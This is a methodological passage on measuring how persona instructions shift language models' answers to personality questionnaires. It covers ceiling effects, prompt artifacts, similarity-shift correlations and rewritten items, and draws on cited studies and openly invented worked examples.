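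A strong instruction makes this worse. If it moves every item to the end of the scale, each shift equals the distance from the item's baseline score to that end, so the pattern of shifts reflects only the baseline. The GPT-3.5 result described earlier, where every agreeableness item earned the maximum score, therefore can't distinguish the two explanations. Banayeeanzade and colleagues ran into both problems. Their models already scored high in agreeableness, which limited any increase, and prompts that included examples of an extraverted person's statements pushed nearly all scores on one extraversion test to 5.

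Log-odds are the most direct remedy because they stretch the ends of the scale, but they also stretch the errors there. A move from *p* = .99 to .999 changes the rating by less than 0.04 points and the log-odds by 2.3, while a move from .5 to .9 changes the rating by 1.6 points and the log-odds by only 2.2. If every sampled answer is a 5, the log-odds are infinite and the researcher has to choose an arbitrary correction.

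A saturated item can still shift when the prompt instructs the opposite pole. In the table, the item at 4.6 falls by 0.93 under the low-pole instruction, nearly three-quarters as far as the item at 3.0. Adding this instruction doubles the number of instructed prompts, and the two poles may not be symmetrical. "You rarely talk" could suggest shyness or sadness as well as introversion, and a model may follow an unflattering description less closely. That could be why Claude 3 Haiku's answer to "Feel comfortable around people" did not change in Kao and Volkova's low-extraversion runs.

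The researcher can also exclude saturated items. This is simple but biases the selection against flattering items, since models tend to start high on them. With only ten items per trait, excluding saturated items may also remove most of the near or remote group.

Instructing both poles is the best default because it relies least on assumptions about the scale. The researcher can then repeat the analysis with log-odds and without the saturated items. If the conclusion changes, it depended on the ceiling. A milder instruction ("You talk a bit more than most people") also helps if it still has a measurable effect.

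### How much the rest of the prompt matters

Even with these precautions, a researcher has to choose one wording for the request to rate the item and one set of symbols for the answers. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues measured how much such choices matter in comparison with the persona. They took five personas from a collection of synthetic biographies, among them a 28-year-old who likes street photography, yoga and coding late at night. They then wrote or collected five versions of each of four other components:

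- the wording of the persona
- the task instruction, which asks for the rating
- the wording of the item
- the option symbols (1–5, I–V, A–E, a–e or x1–x5)

The versions were meant to be equivalent, so only a change of persona should alter the answer. Crossing the four components gives 5⁴ = 625 prompts for each persona and item, or 3,125 per item across the five personas. Schwager and colleagues ran the prompts for the BFI-44 and SD3 questionnaires on 13 open models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and recorded the answer probabilities.

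They compared the resulting distributions by Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability has to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. If one prompt puts all the probability on 3 and another splits it equally between 3 and 4, the distance is 0.5. If the second prompt instead splits it equally between 2 and 4, the distance is 1, although the mean rating is still 3. The difference between two means can be smaller than the distance, as it is here, but never larger.

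The table gives the average distance between pairs of equivalent prompts for the same persona and item, and the share of probability that fell outside the answer options.

| Model | Distance, BFI-44 | Distance, SD3 | Probability outside the options, BFI-44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.815 | 0.803 | .149 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.682 | 0.752 | .113 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.583 | 0.724 | .129 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 0.504 | 0.516 | .181 |
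| Ministral-3-8B | 0.638 | 0.759 | .335 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.592 | 0.740 | .313 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.053 | 1.058 | .095 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.718 | 0.874 | .101 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.603 | 0.752 | .163 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.626 | 0.784 | .001 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.579 | 0.728 | .022 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0.542 | 0.815 | .116 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.643 | 0.877 | .145 |

Equivalent prompts gave answers half a point to a full point apart. Larger models showed smaller differences in the Llama and Qwen families, but not in the other two. In most models, changing the task instruction or the option symbols shifted the answers more than rewording the persona or the item did. Qwen models were especially sensitive to the task instruction, and Llama models to the symbols.

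Schwager and colleagues then calculated how much of the variation each component explained on its own, and from this an artifact share:

artifact share = variation explained by the four equivalent components / (that variation + variation explained by the persona)

If the four components explained 35 per cent of the variation and the persona 20 per cent, the artifact share would be 35/55, or 64 per cent. The persona explained almost none of the variation in the smallest models and more in larger ones, but even at 14 billion parameters some BFI-44 items had artifact shares above 50 per cent. On SD3 the median share was between 80 and 100 per cent for most models.

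These shares compare the total for four artifact components with the persona alone. If all five explained the same amount, the artifact share would be 80 per cent, so a share above 50 per cent doesn't mean that any single formatting choice outweighed the persona. The personas were also weak instructions for this purpose, because a liking for yoga and photography has little bearing on most BFI items, as Schwager and colleagues acknowledge. A direct instruction such as "You have High Extraversion" would probably explain far more.

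The study didn't include large or closed models, so its results may not extend to them. It also didn't reverse the option order. PERSIST gives some reason to expect that larger models vary less, but not that the problem disappears.

Interactions between the components are the main concern for a study of shifts. If the symbols A–E raised every rating by half a point, with or without the instruction, the subtraction would remove the effect. But the individual components left much of the variation unexplained, and Schwager and colleagues attribute this remainder to interactions. The same instruction may therefore produce a different shift in a different template, so a researcher has to measure the shift in several templates.

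### When a shift is large enough to explain

Before interpreting a model's shifts, we need to check whether it gives the same answer to every item. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, found that five of their 56 models did this on a 300-item questionnaire. If a model still does so under instruction, there is no item-level pattern to explain.

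For the remaining items, the researcher first measures how far each irrelevant instruction moves each item from its average over all the irrelevant instructions. The margin is the size that 95 per cent of these movements stay below. The researcher then measures each item's shift from that same average under the trait instruction, in several templates and both option orders, and calculates a 95 per cent confidence interval for the mean shift. The item has moved if the whole interval lies beyond the margin in either direction, and has stayed still if the whole interval lies between minus and plus the margin. Otherwise the result is undecided.

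Suppose the margin is 0.4 points and the researcher uses eight templates (four wordings, each in two option orders). Under "You talk a lot", the item "Start conversations" shifts by 1.0 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2 across templates. The interval runs from 0.83 to 1.17, entirely above the margin, so the item has moved. "Don't mind being the center of attention" shifts by 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.43, which gives an interval from −0.16 to 0.56. Because this interval extends past the margin, the researcher can't report that this remote item stayed still or count it in favour of matching. With 32 templates and the same mean and spread, the interval would run from 0.04 to 0.36, which is within the margin, and the researcher could report that the item stayed still.

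The measurement takes a moderate amount of computation. Fifty items, eight templates and eight prompt conditions (high pole, low pole, five irrelevant instructions and no instruction) make 3,200 prompts. Each prompt needs one call if the model's probabilities are available. If they aren't, sampling each prompt 20 times takes 64,000 calls.

The rule also shows which items can't be tested in a given direction. With a margin of 0.4, an item that starts at 4.6 can't count as having moved upwards, even if every answer becomes a 5. Only the low-pole instruction can provide evidence for that item.

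## Correlating item shifts with similarity to the instruction

The most direct test of instruction matching is to check whether the items that most resemble the instruction also shift the most. The researcher scores each item's similarity to the instruction and correlates these scores with the shifts. This similarity-shift correlation is easy to calculate and report, but a high value doesn't show that the model matched items to the instruction, because construct-level induction can also produce one.

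### Scoring similarity

Take the instruction "You start conversations and talk a lot." There is a different measure of similarity for each version of matching.

For shared words, the simplest measure is the Jaccard index, applied to content words (those left after dropping words such as "you", "and" and "a"):

Jaccard = number of content words in both texts / number of content words in either

If we ignore word endings, the instruction has four content words: start, conversation, talk and lot. The item "Talk to a lot of different people at parties" has five, and two of these, talk and lot, are also in the instruction. Together the two texts contain seven different content words, so the index is 2/7, or .29.

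For meaning, the usual measure is the cosine between the embeddings of the two texts:

cosine = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (length of a × length of b)

Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same with two. The embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5, so their cosine is (12 + 12) / 25 = .96. Unlike the Jaccard index, the cosine can reflect that "Have little to say" is about talking.

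To measure implication, the researcher needs a natural language inference model, which estimates the probability that one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The entailment score can be the probability of implication minus the probability of contradiction. "Start conversations" should score close to 1, "Don't talk a lot" close to −1 and "Don't mind being the center of attention" close to 0. However, these models may also assign a positive score to a conclusion that is only likely, such as "Am the life of the party", which the strict definition of implication excludes.

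Many instructions have several sentences or clauses, so the researcher also has to choose between an item's mean and maximum similarity to them. The table shows Jaccard scores for the whole instruction and for its two clauses, "You start conversations" and "You talk a lot".

| Item | Whole instruction | Mean over clauses | Maximum over clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start conversations | .50 | .50 | 1.00 |
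| Talk to a lot of different people at parties | .29 | .20 | .40 |
| Don't talk a lot | .50 | .50 | 1.00 |
| Have little to say | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Feel comfortable around people | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The maximum is usually better for testing matching, because one sentence that restates an item is enough to determine the answer. If one sentence in a ten-sentence biography restates an item and the others share no words with it, the item's maximum is 1.00 and its mean is .10. However, a longer instruction has more chances to resemble an item by accident, so maxima from instructions of different lengths aren't comparable.

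The researcher should choose the measure before looking at the shifts. Three measures and two ways of combining clauses give six possible correlations, and reporting only the largest would exaggerate the evidence for matching.

### The correlation and its interval

If sᵢ is the similarity of item *i* and dᵢ is its shift, the correlation is

r = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(dᵢ − d̄) / √(Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ(dᵢ − d̄)²)

where s̄ and d̄ are the means over all items. Reverse-keyed items need a consistent sign for both quantities, so the worked example below uses only forward-keyed items.

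The sample size for this correlation is the number of items. Running each prompt a thousand times measures each item's shift more precisely but doesn't add items. For a correlation of .78, the textbook formula gives a 95 per cent interval from .16 to .96 with eight items and from .64 to .87 with 50. Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because the formula assumes that the items are independent, but some, such as "Don't talk a lot" and "Have little to say", are almost the same.

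A better method is to resample the items. The researcher draws a new set of the same size at random, with replacement, recalculates the correlation, and repeats this several thousand times. The middle 95 per cent of the results forms the interval. Near-duplicates should enter or leave the sample together, since drawing them separately would again treat them as independent. Drawing from each trait separately also helps, because with four extraversion items and four others, one unrestricted resample in 128 would contain only one of the two kinds.

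Resampling doesn't remove every dependence. Hsu and colleagues resampled pairs of subscales, but many pairs share a subscale, so they called the resulting intervals descriptive.

### A high correlation without matching

Suppose two models answer eight items with and without the instruction. Model R responds only to restatement, and shifts its answer to each item by twice the item's similarity to the instruction. Model C responds only to the construct, so it shifts its answer to every extraversion item by 1.2 points and doesn't change its other answers. All the numbers are invented.

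| Item | Trait | Similarity | Shift, Model R | Shift, Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start conversations | Extraversion | .9 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Talk to a lot of different people at parties | Extraversion | .7 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Feel comfortable around people | Extraversion | .4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Don't mind being the center of attention | Extraversion | .3 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Make people feel at ease | Agreeableness | .2 | 0.4 | 0 |
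| Get chores done right away | Conscientiousness | .1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Have a vivid imagination | Openness | .1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Am interested in people | Agreeableness | .2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| **Correlation, all items** | | | **1.00** | **.78** |
| **Slope, all items** | | | **2.0** | **1.7** |
| **Slope within extraversion** | | | **2.0** | **0** |

Model C does not use similarity, and its slope within the extraversion items is zero. Its correlation is still .78, and its overall slope is close to Model R's, only because the extraversion items have a higher mean similarity than the others (.575 compared with .15) and are the only items that shift.

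A positive pooled correlation therefore doesn't establish matching. A model that partly matched and partly inferred the trait would be even harder to distinguish from Model R. If such a model shifted its answer to each item by the item's similarity to the instruction and added 0.6 points for extraversion items, the correlation would be .94.

The size of Model C's shift makes no difference to its correlation. If it moved the extraversion items by 0.3 points instead of 1.2, the correlation would still be .78, because that is simply the correlation between similarity and belonging to the target trait. A researcher can therefore calculate it from the item texts before running any model:

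r expected from induction alone = (mean similarity of target items − mean similarity of other items) × √(q(1 − q)) / SD

Here q is the share of items that measure the target trait, and SD is the standard deviation of similarity over all items. In the example, the correlation is (.575 − .15) × .5 / .274 = .78. An observed correlation of about .78 is no reason to prefer matching to induction.

A longer questionnaire wouldn't solve the problem. If it had ten extraversion items and 40 others, and each group kept its mean and spread of similarity, Model C's correlation would rise to .83. The interval would also be narrower, so the researcher would be more confident in the wrong conclusion.

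The regression described earlier separates the two models because it includes trait membership alongside similarity. It gives β = 2 and γ = 0 for Model R, and β = 0 and γ = 1.2 for Model C. This works only because similarity varies among the extraversion items, which also makes contrasts within one trait possible.

### Why items of one trait resemble each other

Model C's correlation would be zero if extraversion items were no more similar to the instruction than other items. But in real questionnaires, items that measure the same construct tend to have related wording. Song and colleagues measured this with the cosine similarity between every pair of items in a questionnaire. Their "clustering gap" is the mean similarity of pairs from the same construct minus the mean similarity of pairs from different constructs.

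| Items | Same construct | Different constructs | Clustering gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| PVQ-40 | .564 | .432 | .132 |
| PVQ-21 | .573 | .427 | .147 |
| BFI-44 | .424 | .328 | .096 |
| BFI-10 | .413 | .341 | .072 |
| Realistic scenarios, by value | .106 | .107 | −.001 |
| Realistic scenarios, by trait | .110 | .106 | .004 |

A behavioural instruction is much like another questionnaire item. "You start conversations and talk a lot" could be an item if "you" were changed to "I", so we expect it to be closer to extraversion items than to others by a similar margin. Instructions that define a trait have the same problem because, as noted earlier, most BFI-44 items are closest to the definition of their own trait.

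The gap differs between traits. In BFI-44, the mean similarity was .503 within agreeableness but only .360 within extraversion, not far above the average of .328 for items of different traits. The gap also depends on the encoder. When Song and colleagues repeated the analysis with four more encoders, the gap for BFI-44 fell as low as .033. Researchers therefore have to calculate it for the instruction, items and encoder they use.

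The realistic scenarios had no gap, which shows that items can measure the same construct without resembling each other. Items like these would make a pooled correlation easier to interpret. But models rarely recognised the trait in the scenarios, so even a model capable of induction might not shift its answers.

Controlling for vocabulary might seem to be a solution, but it removes only some of the resemblance. Feng, Shafiei and colleagues (2026), in *When Respondents Are Scarce*, separated wording from meaning in order to use item texts as prior information when a survey has few respondents. Their main survey had 38 items on nine aspects of managing industrial parks. They compared five versions of item similarity:

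- raw similarity, the cosine between embeddings of the original items
- lexical-only similarity, predicted from surface features such as shared words, letter sequences and length
- residual similarity, the part of raw similarity that those features don't predict
- stripped similarity, calculated after deleting words that occur in at least half of the items
- paraphrase-controlled similarity, which replaces each item's embedding with the average for 30 rewordings by a language model

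For each version they calculated a block contrast, which is the clustering gap divided by the standard deviation of all the similarities:

block contrast = (mean within constructs − mean between constructs) / SD

The contrast is in standard deviations, so it can replace the difference and the SD in the formula for the correlation expected from induction alone. The last column of the table gives this correlation for a construct with a fifth of the items, the share each trait has in the 50-item IPIP questionnaire. The figures are rough because they assume that the instruction resembles the construct's items about as much as those items resemble each other.

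| Version of similarity | Block contrast | Share of raw contrast | Correlation expected from induction alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 1.056 | 100% | .42 |
| Lexical-only | 0.876 | 83% | .35 |
| Residual | 0.668 | 63% | .27 |
| Stripped | 0.899 | 85% | .36 |
| Paraphrase-controlled | 0.884 | 84% | .35 |

The shares don't add up to 100 per cent because the versions overlap. Items about the same thing tend to use the same words, so lexical-only similarity captures some of their meaning. Removing everything the surface features predict still leaves 63 per cent of the contrast. A model that shifts only by construct could therefore produce a positive correlation with any of the five versions.

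Feng and colleagues also analysed a survey of US federal employees and a questionnaire on vocational interests. In these, paraphrasing increased the contrast to 107 and 127 per cent of its raw value, probably because it removed phrases shared by items of different constructs. None of the three questionnaires measures personality, and within the main survey the share of the contrast that remained after paraphrasing ranged from 24 to 135 per cent across constructs. The expected correlations in the table are therefore only a guide to what a personality questionnaire might give. They are well below the .78 in the invented example, where the difference in similarity is about one and a half standard deviations.

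### Overlap controls in a study of edited activations

Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, faced a similar problem when they edited models' activations instead of giving them instructions. For several of their methods, they averaged the difference in activations between texts describing a risk-taker and texts describing a cautious person, and added the result to the model's activations while it answered questionnaires. They tested four open models of seven or eight billion parameters on BFI-44 and on DOSPERT, which asks about specific risky activities.

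A direction might change the answers because it represents a disposition to take risks, or only because its source texts resemble the questionnaire. To check, Kocielnik and colleagues compared every source text with every scored item, using the Jaccard index and embedding cosine, and reported the mean and the maximum. They also built directions from the questionnaire items themselves, by contrasting the highest answer to an item with the lowest. These served as a ceiling control, since no source text could overlap more with the items than the items themselves do. The table gives the maximum overlap.

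| Source of the direction | Compared with | Word overlap | Embedding cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of risky activities | DOSPERT | .300 | .722 |
| DOSPERT items (ceiling control) | DOSPERT | .667 | .859 |
| Big Five adjectives | BFI-44 | .400 | .717 |
| BFI-44 items (ceiling control) | BFI-44 | .400 | .718 |

The descriptions of risky activities were well below the ceiling. One describes someone who "happily bets a large sum on a single hand of cards", whereas DOSPERT's own items include "Betting a day's income at the horse races". Inside the models, the direction from these descriptions was almost unrelated to the one from the DOSPERT items, with a cosine of at most .036. Two directions built from different descriptions of risk-takers had cosines between .58 and .77.

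A low cosine between directions isn't conclusive, though. In the same study, removing a component that made up 5 per cent of a direction's length eliminated 59 per cent of its effect on a behavioural task. Subtracting the unwanted components and measuring the remaining effect gives better evidence. Kocielnik and colleagues removed twelve directions for surface features, including large quantities, rating formats and agreement with the questionnaires' own items. The directions based on descriptions of people kept about two-thirds of their effect on questionnaire answers. This could be an overestimate, because the twelve directions may not cover every surface feature, or an underestimate, because agreeing with a trait's items is part of having the trait, so the subtraction may have removed some of the disposition too.

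The exception was a direction built from Big Five adjectives such as "imaginative", "outgoing" and "sociable", whose overlap with BFI-44 was almost at the ceiling. Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge that the overlap objection is strong here. This matters for prompting studies because lists of adjectives are also commonly used to instruct a model to have a trait.

Sentence form may also affect how much answers shift. The descriptions of risky activities shared more words with DOSPERT than with BFI-44, but the resulting direction shifted BFI-44 answers more. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest this is because their source texts began "Act as if you're someone who", much like the BFI's "I see myself as someone who", whereas DOSPERT items only name an activity. A similarity score based on content words would miss this shared form. A researcher could test whether form matters in prompts by comparing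 "You are someone who talks a lot" with "You talk a lot".

This study doesn't test prompted shifts directly. A model given an instruction can refer back to the wording as it answers each item, but when a researcher adds a direction instead, the source text isn't in the prompt, so the model has no wording to match. Kocielnik and colleagues also gave the source texts as prompts, but they compared the effects on questionnaires with those on risk-taking tasks and didn't relate each item's shift to its overlap with the prompt.

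### What a partial correlation can control for

Another way to allow for wording is a partial correlation, which measures how closely two quantities are related after removing what a third predicts about each. If the correlations between the three quantities are r_xy, r_xz and r_yz, the partial correlation of x and y, controlling for z, is

r_xy·z = (r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

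In a shift study, x would be similarity to the instruction, y the shift and z trait membership. The partial correlation would be undefined for Model C, because trait membership predicts its shifts perfectly and leaves no variation for similarity to explain. Real shifts contain enough noise to make the calculation possible.

Hsu and colleagues used the method on a different question. Their x was the similarity between the directions for two subscales inside the model, y was the correlation between those subscales in people, and z was the similarity of the item texts. As described earlier, the average correlation barely changed when they controlled for text similarity, and the largest drop in any of the 14 models was below .03. Many of the models had correlations near zero, which made the average low and left little room for a drop. The result is more informative for the largest instruction-tuned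 model, whose correlation was .66. If text similarity had correlated at .5 with both x and y, controlling for it would have reduced .66 to (.66 − .25) / .75 = .55.

But a small drop could mean either that the directions don't follow the wording or that the encoder measures the wording badly, so that controlling for its scores removes very little. Hsu and colleagues also report a partial correlation of .69 between the organisation of the directions and the strength of the correlations in the models' answers. This partial correlation controls for model size, so it isn't evidence about wording.

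This result doesn't test prompted shifts directly either. It relates directions inside the model to correlations between people's answers, and the calculation doesn't include how much an instruction changed the model's answer to an item.

### When a weak correlation misleads

A model that matches perfectly can still produce a weak correlation between similarity and shift if the similarity measure is poor, the items vary too little in their similarity to the instruction, or the answers to some items can't shift, so a weak correlation doesn't rule out matching.

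The choice of encoder can make a large difference. Kainz, Labek and Viviani (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Encoders for Semantic Similarity Assessment in Psychological Questionnaires*, tested how well text similarity predicts the strength of correlations between two personality questionnaires. They used the answers of 502 German-speaking people and ran the encoders on the German items and their English versions. Most studies use bi-encoders, which encode each text separately and compare the embeddings. Cross-encoders read both texts together and produce a similarity score directly. The table shows the share of variation (R²) that each kind explained when both started from the same base model.

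| Base model | Encoder | R², German items | R², English items |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM-L6 | Cross-encoder | .004 | .009 |
| MiniLM-L6 | Bi-encoder | .277 | .490 |
| ModernBERT | Cross-encoder | .270 | .276 |
| ModernBERT | Bi-encoder | .028 | .414 |
| RoBERTa | Cross-encoder | .277 | .285 |
| RoBERTa | Bi-encoder | .290 | .123 |

A researcher using the MiniLM-L6 cross-encoder would conclude that wording is almost unrelated to people's answers, but the bi-encoder from the same base model explains nearly half of the variation for the English items. Neither type of encoder was consistently better, and the ModernBERT bi-encoder worked well in English but not in German. R² ranged from .002 to .370 across the twelve cross-encoders that Kainz and colleagues tested.

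These figures show how well each encoder predicts human correlations, but a shift study depends more on how well the encoder detects restatement. An encoder might predict the correlations well because it detects related topics, even if it can't tell a restatement from a remark on the same subject. A more relevant check is to have people rate how far the instruction restates each item, then compare their ratings with the encoder's similarity scores.

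Error in either quantity weakens the correlation by a predictable amount:

expected r = true r × √(reliability of similarity × reliability of shifts)

Reliability is the share of variation in a measurement that isn't error. If Model R's shifts have a reliability of .8 and the similarity scores have a reliability of .5, the expected correlation between the two falls from 1 to .63. If the similarity scores have a reliability of .1, it falls to .28.

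A narrow range of similarity has the same effect. Suppose Model R's shifts include random error with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. In the eight-item example, similarity has a standard deviation of .27, so the expected correlation is about .88. If all the items were about equally similar to the instruction, with a standard deviation of .05, the expected correlation would fall to about .32. The researcher should therefore report the spread of similarity along with the correlation, and write instructions that restate some items and differ greatly from others.

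Saturated items can distort the correlation most because they are often closest to the instruction. Suppose "Start conversations" already averages 4.6 without the instruction and "Talk to a lot of different people at parties" averages 4.4. Model R would raise them by 1.8 and 1.4 points, but they can rise by only 0.4 and 0.6 before reaching 5. If the other six items shift as before, the overall correlation drops from 1 to .41. Within extraversion, the slope changes from 2.0 to −0.4, so the most similar items appear to shift least, even though the model responds only to similarity.

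A positive control can reveal these problems before the researcher interprets a weak result. The simplest is to turn some of the items into instructions, such as "You start conversations" for "Start conversations", and measure how far each instruction shifts the answer to its own item. If the answer doesn't shift even when the instruction repeats the item word for word, its failure to shift under another instruction isn't evidence against matching. The same instructions also test the similarity measure, which should score each item highest against the instruction that repeats it.

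## Changing the wording while keeping the trait the same

Items that measure the target trait usually also resemble the instruction, so researchers can't use a pooled correlation to tell instruction matching from construct-level induction. They can separate the two by changing the wording while keeping the trait the same. The simplest way is to compare a questionnaire's existing items for one trait, but the evidence is weak because these items differ in much more than their wording. Rewriting an item removes some of the other differences. Rewriting the instruction gives even stronger evidence, because the items stay the same and each one can be compared with itself.

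### Near and remote items of one trait

The instruction "You talk a lot" is close to five of the ten IPIP extraversion items and remote from the other five. The within-construct contrast compares how far the two groups move:

contrast = mean keyed shift of near items − mean keyed shift of remote items

The keyed shift is the raw shift with its sign flipped for reverse-keyed items, so a positive value always means more extraversion.

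The comparison is fair only if the two groups of items are otherwise alike. They need similar baselines, because an item that starts at 4.6 has little room to rise. They also need the same mix of forward- and reverse-keyed items, but two of the five talking items are forward-keyed, compared with three of the other five. If a model agreed half a point more with every statement, the mean keyed shift would be −0.1 for the talking items and +0.1 for the rest. The contrast would then be −0.2, even though the model had not responded to the instruction's content. The groups also need to match in desirability. "Have little to say" is unflattering, while "Don't like to draw attention to myself" can sound modest, so a model that favours flattering answers would change its ratings of the two by different amounts.

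Ten items are too few for close matching. With the invented baseline ratings used at the start, only two pairs have exactly the same key and baseline rating. "Start conversations" can be matched with "Don't mind being the center of attention", and "Don't talk a lot" with "Keep in the background". The 300-item IPIP-NEO has 60 items for each trait, so a researcher has far more to choose from.

The reverse comparison keeps similarity constant and changes the trait. "Use difficult words" belongs to the Intellect/Imagination scale, but it is about how a person talks, so an encoder might place it as close to "You talk a lot" as it places some of the more distant extraversion items. If similarity alone drives the shifts, answers to equally similar items should shift by the same amount, whichever trait the items measure.

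None of the prompting results described so far is broken down this way, so the next table uses invented shifts. For items of other traits, a positive shift means a move in the direction the resemblance suggests. For "Use difficult words", that direction is towards agreement.

| Items | Mean similarity | Mean shift |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion, near | .8 | 1.4 |
| Extraversion, remote | .3 | 0.9 |
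| Other traits, as similar as the remote items | .3 | 0.3 |

The within-construct contrast is 0.5 points for a difference of .5 in similarity, so β, the coefficient for similarity, is 1. The mirror comparison gives γ, the coefficient for trait membership, as 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 points. This model therefore responds to both similarity and trait membership, and similarity accounts for only a third of the 0.9-point rise in its remote extraversion items.

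A clear shift in the remote items would be evidence against matching if it exceeded the shift in equally similar items of other traits. If the near items moved and the remote items did not, that would be evidence against construct-level induction, provided the remote items had room to move. A positive contrast alone is not evidence against either explanation, for the same reason that a positive β is not. A contrast of about zero is evidence against matching if the two groups really differ in similarity.

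The number of items limits how precisely the contrast between near and remote items can be estimated. Suppose the shifts within each group have a standard deviation of 0.4. With five items in each group, the 95 per cent interval for a contrast of 0.5 runs from about −0.1 to 1.1, which includes zero. With 30 in each, it runs from about 0.3 to 0.7.

### The facet problem

Near and remote items often measure different facets of the trait, so a smaller shift in answers to the remote items doesn't necessarily mean that the model matched wording. "You talk a lot" is better evidence of sociability than of cheerfulness, energy or a liking for attention, although psychologists count all of these as parts of extraversion. A model that represented people accurately would therefore change its answers to the remote items less.

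Human data can show how much less. If all the items have a similar spread of ratings, then roughly

expected ratio = mean correlation between remote and near items / mean correlation among near items

The expected ratio is the remote shift divided by the near shift for a model that reproduces human correlations. Suppose that in people the talking items correlate at .6 with one another and at .3 with the attention items. The expected ratio is then .5, so a model that moves the talking items by 1.4 points should move the attention items by about 0.7. A shift of 0.7 in the attention items would not be evidence of matching, but a shift of 0.1 would be.

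This benchmark depends partly on wording, though. Kainz and colleagues found that text similarity predicts part of the correlation between people's answers to different items. Some of that may reflect real psychological connections, and some may come from people giving similar answers to similar sentences. If the latter happens, the expected ratio already includes a little matching of wording by the human respondents.

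With several narrow instructions, the same items can be near under one instruction and remote under another. Under "You love being noticed", the attention items are near and the talking items are remote. If each group moves more under its own instruction, differences in baseline or desirability can't be the cause, because the items haven't changed. Matching would produce this result, but so would inferring a facet, so swapping the roles doesn't solve the facet problem.

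If "You talk a lot" produces a large shift in items about cheerfulness, that is especially good evidence for a broad inference, because those items belong to a different facet and don't resemble the instruction. The result is ambiguous only when the remote items move little. To resolve the ambiguity, a researcher needs remote items from the same facet as the near ones. Existing questionnaires have few of these because items in a facet tend to use similar words, but the researcher can write new ones.

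### Rewriting 84 questionnaire items

Song and colleagues rewrote every item of the BFI-44 and the PVQ-40, the personality and values questionnaires they had used to test recognition, to make its construct less obvious. They kept the intended construct, the response format and the direction of scoring. For example, "is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say", and "is reserved" became "lets others do most of the talking at gatherings". They call the new items "cue-reduced" rather than cue-free because an item that gave no hint of its construct couldn't measure it.

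To check the rewriting, they repeated the encoder's comparison with the construct definitions and the yes-or-no recognition test, this time with eight models.

| Check | PVQ-40, original | PVQ-40, rewritten | BFI-44, original | BFI-44, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items closest to their own construct's definition | 77.5% | 42.5% | 77.3% | 47.7% |
| Recognition by models (mean F1) | .70 | .63 | .85 | .68 |

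Random guessing would match about 10 per cent of the PVQ items and 20 per cent of the BFI items to the right definition, so the encoder still found many cues. The models lost less accuracy than the encoder, especially on the PVQ. They could often work out the construct from a description of behaviour.

Song and colleagues then gave the rewritten items to the same eight models and again used η² to measure how consistently the models answered within each construct. The last row gives the average η² when the construct labels are randomly shuffled.

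| Model | BFI-44, original | BFI-44, rewritten | PVQ-40, original | PVQ-40, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | .733 | .306 | .715 | .520 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | .513 | .315 | .598 | .325 |
| Qwen3-235B | .323 | .290 | .580 | .607 |
| Qwen3-30B | .619 | .115 | .339 | .506 |
| Gemma3-27B | .519 | .134 | .669 | .426 |
| Gemma3-4B | .787 | .532 | .601 | .463 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | .146 | .108 | .510 | .322 |
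| GPT-OSS-20B | .300 | .128 | .200 | .286 |
| **Mean** | **.492** | **.241** | **.526** | **.432** |
| Shuffled labels | .094 | .093 | .230 | .231 |

On the BFI-44, consistency fell in every model (p = .004). It exceeded the shuffled-label baseline by .398 with the original items and by .148 with the rewritten ones, so 37 per cent of the structure remained. Seven models were reliably above their baseline with the original items, but only four were with the rewritten ones. On the PVQ-40, consistency fell in five models and rose in three (p = .078), and 68 per cent of the structure remained. Song and colleagues therefore call the evidence strong for the BFI-44 and suggestive for the PVQ-40.

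Answers became less consistent on the questionnaire where recognition fell further, as one would expect if obvious cues help models answer consistently. But this compares only two questionnaires, and individual models vary a great deal. Qwen3-30B's answers lost almost all their structure on the BFI-44 but gained some on the PVQ-40.

The rewritten questionnaires also agreed better with another measure of the same models. Song and colleagues had ranked each model's traits and values by the probability the model gave to realistic responses tagged with each one. The mean rank correlation between this ranking and the questionnaire's rose from .312 to .421 for the PVQ-40 and from .264 to .462 for the BFI-44. A questionnaire with less obvious items may therefore be a slightly better guide to how a model responds elsewhere, although the agreement remained moderate.

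### Base models and instruction-tuned models

To investigate where the sensitivity to cues comes from, Song and colleagues tested four models, two from the Qwen family and two from Gemma, before and after instruction tuning. They tested each version on the original and the rewritten items. Base models, the versions before instruction tuning, don't answer rating questions reliably, so the researchers read the probabilities of the numbered options instead of collecting written answers. The η² values below therefore aren't comparable with those in the previous table.

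| Items | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| PVQ-40, original | .417 | .613 |
| PVQ-40, rewritten | .453 | .447 |
| BFI-44, original | .379 | .361 |
| BFI-44, rewritten | .192 | .163 |

Instruction tuning raised consistency on the original PVQ-40 items in all four pairs, by .196 on average, but average consistency on the rewritten items hardly changed. The gain was smaller for the rewritten items in every pair (p = .0625, the lowest value four pairs can produce in this test). Song and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning strengthens a model's response to a value when the item makes that value easy to recognise.

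The BFI-44 results don't fit this account. Tuning raised consistency in some pairs and lowered it in others, and rewriting the items roughly halved η² in the base models too. Models seem to be sensitive to obvious wording in personality items before they learn to follow instructions.

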